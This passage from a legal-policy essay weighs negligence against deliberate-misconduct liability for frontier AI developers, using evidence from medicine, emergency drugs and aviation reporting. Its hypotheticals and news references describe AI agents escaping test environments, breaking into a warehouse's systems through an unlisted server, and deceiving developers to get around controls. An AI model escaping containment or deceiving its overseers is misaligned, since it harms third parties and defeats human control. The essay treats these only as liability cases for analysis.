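Developers also object that liability slows useful work. In principle, a negligence rule accounts for this, because a court should count delay, and the benefits the public loses by it, as part of the burden of a precaution. If the burden of six more months of testing would outweigh the harm it would prevent, a developer that skips the testing isn't careless. The objection is stronger against strict liability, and when courts make mistakes. Ramakrishnan accepts that even a negligence rule may discourage some valuable features, and suggests that judges dismiss weak claims early or rule that developers owe no duty in some kinds of case. Legislators could also cap damages. These measures would reduce the harm from mistaken verdicts while leaving developers liable for clear carelessness. Limiting liability to deliberate misconduct would be a reasonable response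 only if courts could not tell careful labs from careless ones.

Liability could also shift work to less careful rivals. A start-up with $500 million in assets risks only $10 million a year by taking no precautions, while a careful competitor pays $40 million. A foreign developer may have no assets that an American court can seize. Weil takes the danger of relocation seriously and suggests treaties under which countries would enforce each other's judgments, though he accepts that stronger international coordination may also be needed.

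The strength of this objection depends on what the careful companies would do without liability. Suppose they would take no precautions, and a negligence rule makes half of all deployments safer but drives the other half to rivals who take none. The average cost to society then falls from $200 million to $145 million per deployment. But if the careful companies would have spent the $40 million on precautions anyway, the same shift raises the average cost from $90 million to $145 million. The objection therefore supports a deliberate-misconduct rule only if reputation and values already make leading developers careful. The delay may also matter more than the money, since a lab that pauses for months could lose its lead to a rival. This is a reason to apply the same rule to as many competitors as possible.

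Finally, deliberate harm needs stronger deterrence than mistakes do. A company that harms others for profit will usually try to hide it. If it expects to be caught one time in ten, it expects to pay on average only a tenth of the harm in ordinary compensation, and may decide the harm is worth causing. A developer that is merely careless will choose the right precautions if it expects to pay ordinary compensation and has enough money to do so. Heavier penalties could make it spend wastefully. If courts tripled damages for carelessness, the developer would find the $20 million of useless audits and paperwork worth buying at a 13% chance of a mistaken verdict instead of 40%.

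This is a good reason to reserve punitive damages for recklessness and worse, at least where the developer can pay for the harm and victims usually win. Where victims can't recover damages, Weil's case for charging careless developers more remains strong. But the difference between deliberate harm and mistakes justifies only reducing the damages for mistakes, not eliminating them. If a careless developer owed nothing, it would lose the financial reason to spend the $40 million.

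## What happened when other fields were released from negligence liability

Nobody has tested whether AI developers would take fewer precautions if freed from negligence claims. The best substitute evidence comes from American medicine, because some doctors there have been free of such claims while others remained exposed to them.

Researchers have measured how changes in liability law affect defensive medicine and patient injuries. Defensive medicine is the tests and treatments that doctors order mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits. It resembles the $20 million of audits and paperwork that a developer might buy to satisfy a jury. The two outcomes are easy to confuse, but a change in the law could affect either one without affecting the other.

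### Emergency doctors in three states

In 2003, Texas stopped holding emergency doctors liable for ordinary negligence, and Georgia and South Carolina did the same in 2005. Georgia and South Carolina now require gross negligence, and Texas requires "willful and wanton negligence". *The Effect of Malpractice Reform on Emergency Department Care* (Waxman, Greenberg and colleagues, 2014) treats these as the same standard. According to UCLA Health's *Laws that protect physicians from malpractice lawsuits may not change the way they practice*, patients must prove that the doctor consciously disregarded the need for reasonable care, knowing that serious injury was likely. The three states therefore came close to a deliberate-misconduct rule. Their standard is harder to prove than gross negligence in California, where courts don't require such awareness.

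Waxman and colleagues studied 3,868,110 emergency visits to 1,166 hospitals between 1997 and 2011 by patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. They compared changes in Texas, Georgia and South Carolina with changes in ten neighbouring states. If fear of lawsuits had been causing unnecessary care, scans and hospital admissions should have fallen after the reforms, but they did not. Charges per visit fell by 3.6% in Georgia (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 6.2) and showed no reduction in Texas or South Carolina.

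Near-immunity therefore saved little money. The researchers did not measure whether more patients were hurt. Doctors who ordered as many scans as before may still have read them less carefully. Doctors may also have worried less about being sued by Medicare patients than by younger ones, because retired people have little lost income to sue for.

### Patients who cannot sue

Since the Supreme Court decided *Feres v. United States* in 1950, members of the US armed forces have been unable to sue the government over injuries connected with their service. Congress softened this rule for medical malpractice in 2019 with the Stayskal Act, named after a former Marine whose cancer military doctors had failed to diagnose, as Task & Purpose reports. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, used records from 2003 to 2013, before the change. Whether a patient could sue depended on who the patient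 was and where the treatment took place:

| Patient | Military hospital | Civilian hospital |
|---|---|---|
| On active duty | Cannot sue | Can sue |
| Dependant or retired | Can sue | Can sue |

Military and civilian hospitals differ in many ways besides liability, so Frakes and Gruber measured the gap between them for active-duty patients and subtracted the gap for patients who could sue in either place. They also used the closure of several base hospitals, which moved active-duty patients from care they couldn't sue over to care they could.

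The records covered nearly 12 million people, though the analysis focused on those admitted to hospital. Immunity reduced spending on their care by about 5%. Patients who could not sue also received 22% less diagnostic testing, according to NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), a summary of an earlier version of the study. Frakes and Gruber found no measurable harm to patients.

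This study is the best evidence for releasing professionals from negligence claims, but it does not show that doing so is harmless. If a hospital stay costs $10,000, immunity saves $500. If we value a life at $10 million, one extra death per 20,000 patients would cancel that saving. If the death rate were otherwise 0.5%, the extra death would raise it to 0.505%, a change too small for a study like this to detect reliably.

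The NBER paper also notes that military doctors are more likely than other doctors to earn a salary and that their active-duty patients are unusually healthy. The same doctors treat dependants who can sue, and may bring the careful habits they learned with those patients to their active-duty patients. A profession with no exposure to negligence claims at all might behave differently.

### Damages caps and injuries in hospital

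Many states have kept the negligence standard but capped damages for pain and suffering, which generally make up over half of a malpractice award. Under a cap, doctors still owe compensation for carelessness, but each claim is worth less, so lawyers have less reason to bring it. *The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) studied five states that introduced caps between 2003 and 2005, counting preventable events such as accidental cuts during surgery and wounds that reopened afterwards. Patient safety gradually got worse in those five states compared with states that made no change.

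Jack Needleman, a health policy researcher at UCLA, told Medical Xpress (2022) that the most detailed research, apparently this study, found a 16% increase in preventable events. The five states include Texas, Georgia and South Carolina, which also changed their standard for emergency care in those years, so the cap may not explain the whole increase there. Even so, injuries seem to have risen in a group of states that includes the three where Waxman and colleagues found almost no change in emergency spending, and someone who looked only at spending might conclude that the reforms had changed nothing.

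Other researchers have not found the same effect. In *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, Frakes and Jena (2014) used hospital records from 1979 to 2005 and found no clear change after caps in deaths from selected conditions, avoidable hospital admissions or injuries to mothers during childbirth. They also found no clear effect on cancer screening, using survey data up to 2008. Their margins of error allow for modest harm but not for large effects. For childbirth injuries, for example, the upper limit was a 5.7% rise. The hospital records end just as the caps that Zabinski and Black studied were taking effect, so both results could be correct for their own periods.

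The wider literature is closer to Frakes and Jena's result. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies published since 1990. Of the 20 that examined deaths outside childbirth care, 15 found no evidence that greater liability reduced them. None of the six studies of readmissions found a benefit. Of the 16 studies of childbirth care, nine found no evidence of a benefit and seven found only limited evidence. An earlier version of Zabinski and Black's paper was an outlier. It linked caps on damages to more injuries in 62 of 93 statistical models of non-fatal harm outside childbirth, but showed no consistent rise in deaths. The reviewers saw no obvious flaw in it apart from its narrow focus on caps.

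Nearly all of these studies compare more liability with less, and only Frakes and Gruber's military study compares liability with none. If the first $100,000 of possible damages makes a hospital careful, raising possible damages to $1 million may not make it much more careful, but removing liability altogether could still do harm.

### Why greater liability has changed so little

Mello and colleagues offer several explanations. Most negligent injuries never lead to a claim, and many of the claims patients do bring have uncertain or no merit, so doctors don't regard being sued as reliable evidence that they did something wrong. Insurers normally pay the damages and seldom raise an individual doctor's premium because of a claim. Doctors also complain that they cannot tell what the law requires of them. And some errors are momentary lapses that a doctor cannot prevent by deciding to be careful.

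Frakes and Jena add an explanation that matters more for AI. In malpractice cases, courts have generally judged doctors by what other doctors customarily do. If a scan would save lives but few doctors order it, a doctor who skips it is following custom and has little to fear from a lawsuit, however large the possible damages. Raising or capping those damages would therefore hardly change how many doctors order it.

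Researchers studied what happened when about 14 states stopped judging doctors by local custom and began judging them by national standards. In states where care had been worse than average, the change raised the level of care the law required. After allowing for other differences between states, the researchers found that deaths, avoidable admissions and childbirth injuries then fell by 9% to 42%, depending on the measure. Where care had been better than average, the new rule allowed doctors to do less. Most measures of quality there did not get worse, though preventable complications in childbirth rose by 11%.

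These are large effects for a change in a legal rule, and they rest on few states. Places with unusually poor care might have improved anyway, although Frakes and Jena found no sign that they had begun to catch up before the law changed. If the results are right, liability improves care when it requires people to do better than they already do. They also give some support to limiting liability, because most doctors who were already doing well did not become less careful when the law expected less.

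Frontier developers would face a different negligence rule from the one in most of these studies, because courts that follow *The T.J. Hooper* can find a whole industry careless. Negligence claims may therefore improve precautions at AI labs more than they have in medicine. But courts would first have to identify better precautions, and there is no established national standard for containing AI agents.

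### Companies that make emergency medicines

The Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act of 2005 allows the US health secretary to grant immunity from most liability to those who make, distribute or administer vaccines, drugs and devices for a public health emergency. The declaration for Covid-19, issued in 2020, runs until the end of 2029. People can sue a protected company only over a death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct.

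Wilful misconduct under the act requires that the defendant acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, knew that there was no legal or factual justification, and disregarded a known or obvious risk so great that the harm was highly likely to outweigh the benefit. The act expressly makes this harder to prove than recklessness. A vaccine maker that knowingly ran an unjustified risk might therefore keep its protection, whereas an AI developer that did the same would lose its protection under Illinois's SB 3444.

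However, the Food and Drug Administration still reviews evidence about a product covered by the PREP Act before allowing its use, even in an emergency. A federal fund can also pay for serious injuries without proof of fault, though it has compensated very few of the thousands of people who applied over Covid-19 products. SB 3444 requires no regulator's approval and creates no compensation fund, so a legislature that wanted to treat AI developers like vaccine makers would have to add both.

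The act is a poor test of how removing liability affects precautions, because it protected makers nationwide at the same time, leaving no comparison group. Regulators would also have examined the products whether or not injured people could sue.

Many states protected care homes from negligence claims during the pandemic too. New York's 2020 law left homes liable for gross negligence, recklessness and intentional harm, and the legislature repealed it a year later. A simple comparison of state death rates would be misleading because some of the hardest-hit states were among the first to grant protection, and homes were short of staff, tests and masks at the same time.

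There is little research on care homes in ordinary times. Mello and colleagues include two studies. In one, a home's recent record of claims was not linked to better scores on any of nine measures of quality. In the other, homes in places with more claims used slightly more registered nurses relative to other nursing staff. Where claims were one standard deviation higher, a fairly large difference, the ratio was 2.4% higher. The other two measures in that study showed no significant benefit.

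### Does liability make companies more careful at all?

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, doubts that tort liability leads companies to take precautions. In an exchange with readers of his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, he said a "wide empirical literature" casts serious doubt on that effect, and he called the assumption that negligence liability will work wishful thinking. Ball didn't name the studies, but most of the medical literature fits his description. The evidence outside medicine is not decisive either. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, called the question of whether tort law deters "maddeningly inconclusive" in its review of an early draft of Zabinski and Black's paper.

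The military study is hard to reconcile with the strongest form of Ball's doubt, that liability has no effect on behaviour, because patients who could not sue received 22% less testing. But the extra tests doctors gave to patients who could sue had no benefit that Frakes and Gruber could measure. This suggests a different worry, that AI developers would respond to negligence claims by producing more documents and refusing more harmless requests without making their systems much safer.

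Liability might make people less safe by raising the price of medicines and protective equipment. Mello and colleagues describe a 2008 study by Shepherd of accidental deaths, other than those in motor vehicles, under six kinds of tort reform. Deaths rose after two reforms, fell after two, and did not change significantly after the other two. Mello and colleagues had doubts about the study's methods, so it is weak evidence in either direction.

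One reader who replied to Ball argued that prices, including the price liability puts on harm, influence companies imperfectly but better than most alternatives, but was somewhat sceptical that negligence liability would manage extreme risks well. Deterrence is only one reason to make careless companies pay, however. The reader also pointed out that somebody has to bear the loss, and it seems wrong to leave it with a bystander who wasn't careless and couldn't have prevented it. Even if every study had found that liability prevented no accidents, the warehouse company would still have a reasonable claim to be paid for its food.

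### Doctors and frontier developers

Some of the reasons liability has little effect on doctors are weaker for AI companies. Mello and colleagues expect organisations to respond more than individual doctors do, because claimants sue them more often and their insurance premiums depend more on their record. Many organisations also self-insure, so they pay for their own carelessness. A frontier developer would probably feel a $50 million award, whereas an insured doctor would not. The military hospital study also suggests that staff can respond to claims their employer would have to pay, because a dependant who sues over care there sues the federal government rather than the doctor.

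A developer also makes its most important safety choices centrally. The threat of a lawsuit can't make a doctor less tired at the end of a long shift, but it can lead a lab's managers to order a second check of every test environment. That one decision covers thousands of tests, so liability can make a large difference by influencing only a few people.

Releasing doctors from liability may be safer than releasing developers for another reason. Doctors meet the people they might injure, and a licensing board can end their careers over carelessness that no patient could sue for. An AI lab may never have heard of the company its agent breaks into, and no board licenses its engineers. The military study is therefore only limited evidence that developers would stay careful if they could no longer be sued for negligence.

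Medical researchers can look for the effects of a legal change in millions of hospital records, but nobody will have comparable data on AI catastrophes. Suppose five developers each run agents that have a 2% chance per year of causing a disaster without precautions, or 0.5% with them. Over ten years, the chance of no disaster is 36% if none of the developers takes precautions and 78% if they all do. A legislature that removed negligence liability could easily see a decade without a disaster and conclude that the change had been safe, even if every developer had become careless. Smaller break-ins would happen more often and could provide an earlier warning, but only if developers recorded and disclosed them.

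## What each standard does to record-keeping, reporting and safety research

Records of small accidents, test results and warning signs help a lab make its models safer, but they can also help a victim prove that the lab was at fault, which can discourage the lab from keeping them. If a lab is liable only for deliberate misconduct, it has a reason not to find out about dangers. Liability for negligence gives it a reason to find out, but sometimes also a reason not to write down what it finds.

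### Reasons not to look

Suppose one in five of a lab's models has a hidden tendency to break out of test environments, though nobody at the lab knows this. Testing a model for the flaw costs $1 million, repairing it costs $4 million, and an unrepaired model has a 10% chance of causing $300 million of damage. Testing every model and repairing the flawed ones would cost the lab an average of $1.8 million per model. Never testing would cost the lab nothing, but would expose other people to $6 million in expected harm per model.

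Under a deliberate-misconduct rule, the lab would not have to pay for that harm, because nobody there knew of the danger. If it cared only about money, it would not test. Under a negligence rule, it would be liable if a reasonable lab would have run the test, so testing would save it an average of $4.2 million per model.

Patent law already gives companies a reason to stay uninformed. A company that uses a patented invention owes compensation even if it has never heard of the patent, but a court can triple the damages if the infringement was deliberate. Many technology companies have therefore told their engineers not to read other people's patents. If liability for AI accidents depended on whether a lab knew of the risk, lawyers might give labs similar advice about rivals' incident reports and published safety research. Under a negligence rule, following that advice would not protect a lab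 if reasonable labs read such work.

### Wilful blindness

Courts can treat people who deliberately avoid the truth as if they knew it. The leading American case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011). Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, bought a French rival's deep fryer overseas, where it carried no American patent markings, and copied all but its cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check for patents but didn't tell him about the copying. He missed the rival's patent and cleared the product. The Court held that a jury could find that Pentalpha believed the fryer was probably patented and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it.

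The Court rejected the lower court's broader test, under which deliberate indifference to a known risk was enough. According to the law firm Miller & Chevalier, few if any courts had previously required separate proof of deliberate actions to avoid knowledge. The decision concerned patents, but the Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* notes that the Court's test could apply to every federal crime that requires knowledge.

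A head of testing would probably meet the test if an engineer told her that an agent was almost certainly getting online and she ordered him to delete the logs without reading them. A lab that never kept logs probably would not meet it, because nobody there believed an agent was likely to get online, and failing to look is not a deliberate step to avoid the truth.

The doctrine of wilful blindness adds little to a rule that already covers recklessness. Anyone who believes a danger is highly probable is aware of a substantial risk, and is usually reckless if she goes ahead without a good reason. The doctrine matters more under laws that require knowledge. It doesn't cover a lab that stopped looking for dangers before anyone there became suspicious.

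Prosecutors have other options when they cannot prove knowledge. *The 'New' Willful Blindness Doctrine After Global-Tech* (Savage and McCrary, 2012) describes a "collective knowledge" doctrine that adds together what different employees know. It could help against a lab whose teams each knew only part of the danger. A federal appeals court accepted this reasoning against a bank in 1987, but other courts have been reluctant to combine employees' partial knowledge into a guilty state of mind. The doctrine also requires somebody to have discovered each fact. The paper also mentions the "responsible corporate officer" doctrine, which drops the knowledge requirement, so an executive can go to jail without knowing about the wrongdoing.

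Autonomous agents make knowledge even harder to prove. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) imagine a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates other agents, which copy protected material on a large scale. The user's lawful request isn't evidence that he knew about the copying or avoided learning of it. They propose that courts examine the system itself, treating its pursuit of goals as evidence about intent, its predictions as evidence about foresight, and its safety features as evidence about care. A lab would then gain less by keeping its staff's concerns out of written records. But weak safety features are as consistent with carelessness as with knowingly taking a risk, so this evidence would be more useful for proving negligence than recklessness.

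### Safety documents in court

In an American lawsuit, claimants can generally obtain what employees wrote about their work and use it against the employer. A company that destroys documents when it expects a lawsuit risks penalties, and the judge may tell jurors they can assume the documents were unfavourable. But ordinary negligence law seldom requires a company to create such documents.

Companies have some reason to worry about how jurors will interpret their records. In an experiment published in 2000, the economist W. Kip Viscusi found that mock jurors tended to punish a company more if it had weighed the cost of a safety improvement against the lives it would save. A jury may therefore punish a company for doing the kind of analysis that Learned Hand's formula calls for.

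There is good evidence from cybersecurity that exposure to lawsuits can suppress useful records. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed people who investigate and insure data breaches, and reported in 2023 that lawyers often discourage investigators from making written recommendations, or from writing a report at all. The lawyers fear that a court will order the company to give these documents to claimants. The hacked company then has less written advice on how to prevent the next breach. These companies also faced regulators and contract claims, so negligence law was only part of the reason for the lawyers' caution.

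Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues argue in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) that good records protect careful companies. They cite research in the nuclear industry, including discussions with judges, lawyers and insurers, which found that documenting good governance can reduce a company's liability and make insurance and finance easier to obtain. They expect American courts to consider voluntary standards, including the AI risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The framework's companion guide suggests that developers prepare a plan to stop developing a system if it is unacceptably risky.

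Kierans and colleagues go too far when they say that a company without such a plan would be liable for any damage that follows. A court would treat the framework as evidence rather than law, and the victim would still have to prove that a plan would have prevented the accident. But a lab that had written a plan and followed it would have a much better defence than one whose staff could only say they had been careful.

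Whether a company looks for danger depends on its regulators and culture as well as its legal incentives. Kierans and colleagues cite a study that found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge in the governance of Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. Japanese law already made nuclear operators liable without proof of fault and without a financial limit, so ignorance would not have helped them against a compensation claim.

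### A flaw the lab cannot yet fix

Suppose a safety team finds that an agent tries to leave its test environment in one run out of 200. The team doesn't know why, and a fix will take months. The team can record the problem and tell the managers, or mention it to a few colleagues and move on. If the agent later spoils a warehouse of food, the lab's legal position depends on how it responded to the team's finding.

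| What the lab did | Deliberate-misconduct rule | Negligence rule |
|---|---|---|
| Never ran the test | Not liable | Liable if a reasonable lab would have run it |
| Found the flaw, wrote nothing down and continued unchanged | Probably liable, but awareness is hard to prove | Probably liable, and the victim need not prove awareness |
| Recorded the flaw and continued unchanged | Probably liable, with written proof of awareness | Probably liable, with a risk of punitive damages |
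| Recorded the flaw, isolated the agent and watched every run | Probably not liable | Not liable if these precautions were reasonable |

Under the deliberate-misconduct rule, the written warning may decide the case against a lab that changed nothing in response. Without it, the warehouse company would have to find an employee who remembered the conversation and was willing to talk about it. Under the negligence rule, the company could win without the warning by showing that a reasonable lab would have tested the agent and contained it. The warning would still strengthen the company's case and might lead to punitive damages, so under either rule, a lab that intended to do nothing would prefer not to have put the warning in writing.

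A lab that intends to act on the flaws it finds has much less to fear from recording them. It may be able to contain a flaw it cannot repair, for instance by disconnecting the software server or postponing the riskiest runs. If it writes down why it chose those precautions, it can show jurors what the team knew at the time, which also helps counter hindsight bias. The record protects a careful lab under both rules, but only the negligence rule penalises a lab that never ran the test.

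One advantage of the deliberate-misconduct rule is that employees could admit mistakes more freely after an accident. An engineer who forgot to list a server could say so, because an honest mistake would be a defence. Under a negligence rule, her admission could lose her employer the case, and the employer's lawyers might tell her to say nothing. Other labs would then learn less from the accident.

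### How aviation protects people who report mistakes

Aviation regulators dealt with the same problem by protecting the people who report mistakes. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a voluntary reporting programme in 1975. Pilots, mechanics and others send their reports to the space agency NASA, which removes identifying details before anyone at the FAA can see them. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the current terms. The FAA will not fine a person or suspend her licence for a violation if:

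- the violation was inadvertent and not deliberate;
- it did not involve a crime or an accident, or show a lack of qualification or competence;
- the FAA had not found her in violation of its rules in the previous five years;
- she sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when she knew or should have known about it.

The FAA may still record the violation, and it can investigate if it learns about the incident from another source. Even then, the report would spare the pilot the penalty if she met the conditions. AOPA's *Legal Briefing* describes a pilot who climbed into cloud without contacting anyone, although other aircraft might have been approaching. A judge decided this was not inadvertent and suspended him for 240 days. On appeal, the National Transportation Safety Board said the programme does not protect deliberate conduct that reflects a "wanton disregard" of safety.

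EU Regulation 376/2014 makes reporting compulsory for many aviation workers. Under Article 16, authorities must not bring proceedings over an unpremeditated or inadvertent violation that they learn about only from a required or voluntary report, though national criminal law can override this. Employers may not penalise staff for what they report. Workers lose these protections for wilful misconduct, or for a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" combined with a profound failure of professional responsibility. The Finnish regulator Traficom reads these exceptions as wilful misconduct and gross negligence. A worker could therefore lose protection over an obvious danger that she never noticed. Illinois's SB 3444 would protect an AI developer that made the same mistake, unless a court found its conduct reckless.

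#### What happened in Denmark

Danish aviation shows how strongly disclosure rules can affect incident reporting. *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by an official at the Danish aviation authority, recounts how freedom-of-information law forced the authority to reveal the contents of reports in 1997. The authority received half as many reports in 1998 as in 1996. Parliament changed the law in 2001. According to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024), staff who report an incident within 72 hours are now immune from prosecution and discipline, except in cases such as accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. Failing to report is punishable by a fine, and revealing a confidential report is an offence.

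Over the next two years, reports about flight operations rose by more than 75%, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003). The authority received 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002. Parliament had made reporting compulsory, confidential and non-punitive at the same time, so the increase doesn't show how much each change contributed. The fall after 1997 suggests that confidentiality matters a great deal by itself.

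The reports helped the authority trace runway incursions, in which an aircraft enters a runway without clearance, mainly to leisure flying at one airport with a complicated layout. In Christensen's figures, incursions by Danish private aircraft fell from 52 in 2003 to nine in 2006. The figures are small and have no comparison group, but the authority could not have found the pattern without reports.

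Experience elsewhere is similar. Dekker and Laursen, who study aviation safety, say that reports rose greatly when schemes became confidential and fell sharply when court proceedings threatened to expose the people who reported. FlightGlobal cites Dutch air traffic controllers as an example of staff avoiding attention after the authorities prosecuted three controllers in 2000 over an incident at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport.

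#### The airline still pays

These schemes protect individual workers from punishment but do not release airlines from paying people they injure. The preamble to the EU regulation says that third parties keep any right to sue they have under national law.

On most international flights, the Montreal Convention makes the airline liable if an accident kills or injures a passenger. The airline cannot avoid or limit its liability for the first 151,880 special drawing rights of damage, a threshold set out in ICAO's *2024 Revised Limits of Liability Under the Montreal Convention 1999* (2024). Special drawing rights are an international unit of account, and IATA (2024), the airlines' trade association, valued that sum at about $200,500. There is no overall cap, but Deneys' *Soaring limits airline liability under Montreal Convention 1999* explains that the airline can avoid liability above the threshold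 by showing that it was not negligent.

A pilot who makes an honest mistake may keep her licence while her airline compensates an injured passenger. An equivalent rule for AI would protect the engineer who reported leaving a server off a list, while her employer paid for the spoiled food. The aviation example therefore supports treating staff leniently, but it is a poor argument for excusing AI companies from liability for negligence.

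### Reporting duties at AI developers

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

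SB 53's definition covers few accidents. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The warehouse break-in would probably not qualify, because it injured nobody. A state that wanted early warnings would need to collect reports about smaller accidents and near misses, as aviation authorities do.

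SB 53 also protects whistleblowers who are responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against these employees for telling a manager, the state's attorney general or a federal authority that they reasonably believe its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The same protection covers reports that the developer has broken the act. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. These rules make it harder for managers to conceal a known danger. But an engineer who reports her own mistake in an ordinary test might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected legal violations but not admissions of mistakes.

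Ordinary negligence law already applied when Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed the break-ins of 2026, so the threat of negligence claims doesn't prevent all disclosure. But nobody knows how many incidents labs did not disclose, and both companies were under intense public scrutiny. LASST, the non-profit that is suing OpenAI, filed its case about five weeks after the company published its technical report. Another lab's lawyers may now recommend publishing a shorter report.

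### Keeping safety reports out of evidence

Lawmakers could reduce this fear by creating a privilege, a rule that stops claimants from obtaining certain documents or using them in court. SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law but does not prevent claimants from using them as evidence. American judges have mostly declined to create a general privilege for companies' internal safety reviews. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), a federal appeals court refused to protect a shipping company's routine reviews because it thought companies had enough other reasons to carry them out.

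Congress has created narrower privileges. Under a 2022 law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, claimants cannot obtain or use a company's required report to the government, or documents written solely to prepare it, but they can obtain other documents about the attack. If a state copied this rule for AI incidents, the warehouse company could not use the lab's report to the state, which would be a convenient summary and might include a frank admission. It could still obtain the agent's logs and the safety team's original warning, and question the engineer under oath.

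A privilege for all internal safety documents would cost victims much more. Suppose AI agents cause ten break-ins a year, each doing $50 million of damage, and victims win 60% of their claims with the documents but only 30% without them. Without the privilege, victims bear $200 million of uncompensated losses a year. With it, each break-in would leave an average of $35 million uncompensated, so victims as a group would come out ahead only if the privilege prevented at least five of the ten. Labs would also expect to pay half as much for each break-in, which would weaken their reason to act on the safety problems they found.

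How much victims are harmed by keeping safety reports out of court also depends on the fault standard. Under strict liability, the harm is small because they do not need to know what the company's staff thought. This is one reason confidential reporting suits airlines, which owe passengers roughly the first $200,000 of damages regardless of fault. Under a negligence rule, victims need evidence about the company's precautions, though Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine would let them reach a jury with less of it. Under a deliberate-misconduct rule, they must prove that somebody was aware of the danger, usually using documents that a broad privilege would hide.

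A narrow privilege for reports to regulators, with a duty to keep the underlying records, would let labs be somewhat more candid with only modest harm to victims. Courts could enforce the duty with a rule from the EU's abandoned AI Liability Directive. As Kierans and colleagues explain, if an AI provider ignored an order to disclose evidence, courts would have presumed that it had breached its duty of care, though the provider could have rebutted the presumption. A legislature could extend that presumption to developers that failed to keep the required records. It should also bar a lab from relying in its own defence on a report it has kept out of evidence. Otherwise, jurors would see only the reports that helped the lab.

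## Who takes safety jobs at AI companies when mistakes are punished

The fault standard may also influence who does safety work. Suppose the lab whose agent escaped through an unlisted server is hiring a new head of testing. Liability for negligence might deter careless candidates, who can expect to get into trouble eventually. But it might instead deter careful candidates, who know that everyone makes mistakes, and leave the job to people who never doubt themselves. The result depends on how well courts can tell good work from bad, how well candidates know their own faults, and who pays when something goes wrong.

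### Two candidates for one job

Suppose two candidates are considering a job as head of testing. The job is worth $30,000 a year more to each of them than her next best option, but a finding of negligence would cost her $1 million. Since $30,000 is 3% of $1 million, a candidate who cares only about money will accept if she thinks her risk of being found negligent is below 3% a year. One candidate is careful, and her own mistakes would cause an accident in 1% of years. The other is careless, and hers would cause an accident in 5% of years.

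If courts make no errors, the careful candidate expects to lose $10,000 a year and takes the job, while the careless one expects to lose $50,000 and turns it down.

Now suppose that courts sometimes blame the head of testing for accidents that were not her fault, perhaps because of hindsight bias, and that this adds three percentage points to anyone's risk. The careful candidate now faces a risk of 4%, so she declines. The careless candidate's risk is really 8%, but she is overconfident and estimates it at 0.5%, including the risk of a mistaken verdict. She accepts, so the lab hires the worse candidate.

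| | Both candidates know their own risk | The careless candidate believes her risk is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Courts make no errors | Only the careful candidate joins | Both join |
| Court errors add three points | Neither joins | Only the careless candidate joins |

The result reverses, so that the careless candidate takes the job and the careful one declines it, only if courts are inaccurate and the careless candidate is also overconfident. With court errors alone, neither candidate takes the job, while with overconfidence alone, both are willing to take it.

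Overconfidence of this kind is plausible. In a 1999 study, the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning found that the students who scored lowest on tests of skills such as logic and grammar were on average at the 12th percentile but placed themselves at the 62nd. Part of that gap is a statistical artefact, since people at the bottom of a ranking have little room to guess too low. And the best students still rated themselves higher than the worst students rated themselves. For punishment to deter careful candidates more than careless ones, the careless would have to rate themselves safer than the careful do, which is a stronger assumption.

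The lab could also win back the careful candidate by paying more. If it added $20,000 to the salary, she would accept any risk below 5%, and hers is 4%. A careless candidate who knew her true risk of 8% would still decline.

Under a deliberate-misconduct rule, both candidates join in all four cases, as long as neither would knowingly run an unjustified risk and courts rarely mistake carelessness for recklessness. The rule deters neither the careful candidate nor the careless one, so the lab has to tell them apart itself.

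### Who pays for an employee's mistake

In a civil case, the head of testing almost certainly wouldn't pay the $1 million herself, although the example assumes she would. Claimants usually sue the company, and California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, requires employers to cover losses that employees incur as a direct result of doing their jobs. Many companies also promise in writing to indemnify senior staff, and buy insurance to cover the cost.

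Suppose the lab and its insurer bear $950,000 of the $1 million. The employee bears the other $50,000 through months spent with lawyers and damage to her reputation. Even at her true risk of 8%, the careless candidate then expects to lose only $4,000 a year, and the careful one expects to lose $2,000, so both take the job. If employers pay for civil negligence, liability does little to deter either careful or careless people.

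However, the lab now has a reason to choose between them. If each accident costs it $50 million in damages, hiring the careful candidate instead of the careless one saves it $2 million a year. That would justify practical tests, thorough reference checks and a higher salary. Under a deliberate-misconduct rule, the lab would owe nothing for either candidate's honest mistakes, so it would save no damages by hiring the more careful one. The case for company liability therefore depends on the lab's ability to recognise careful people in interviews, not on candidates' ability to judge their own faults.

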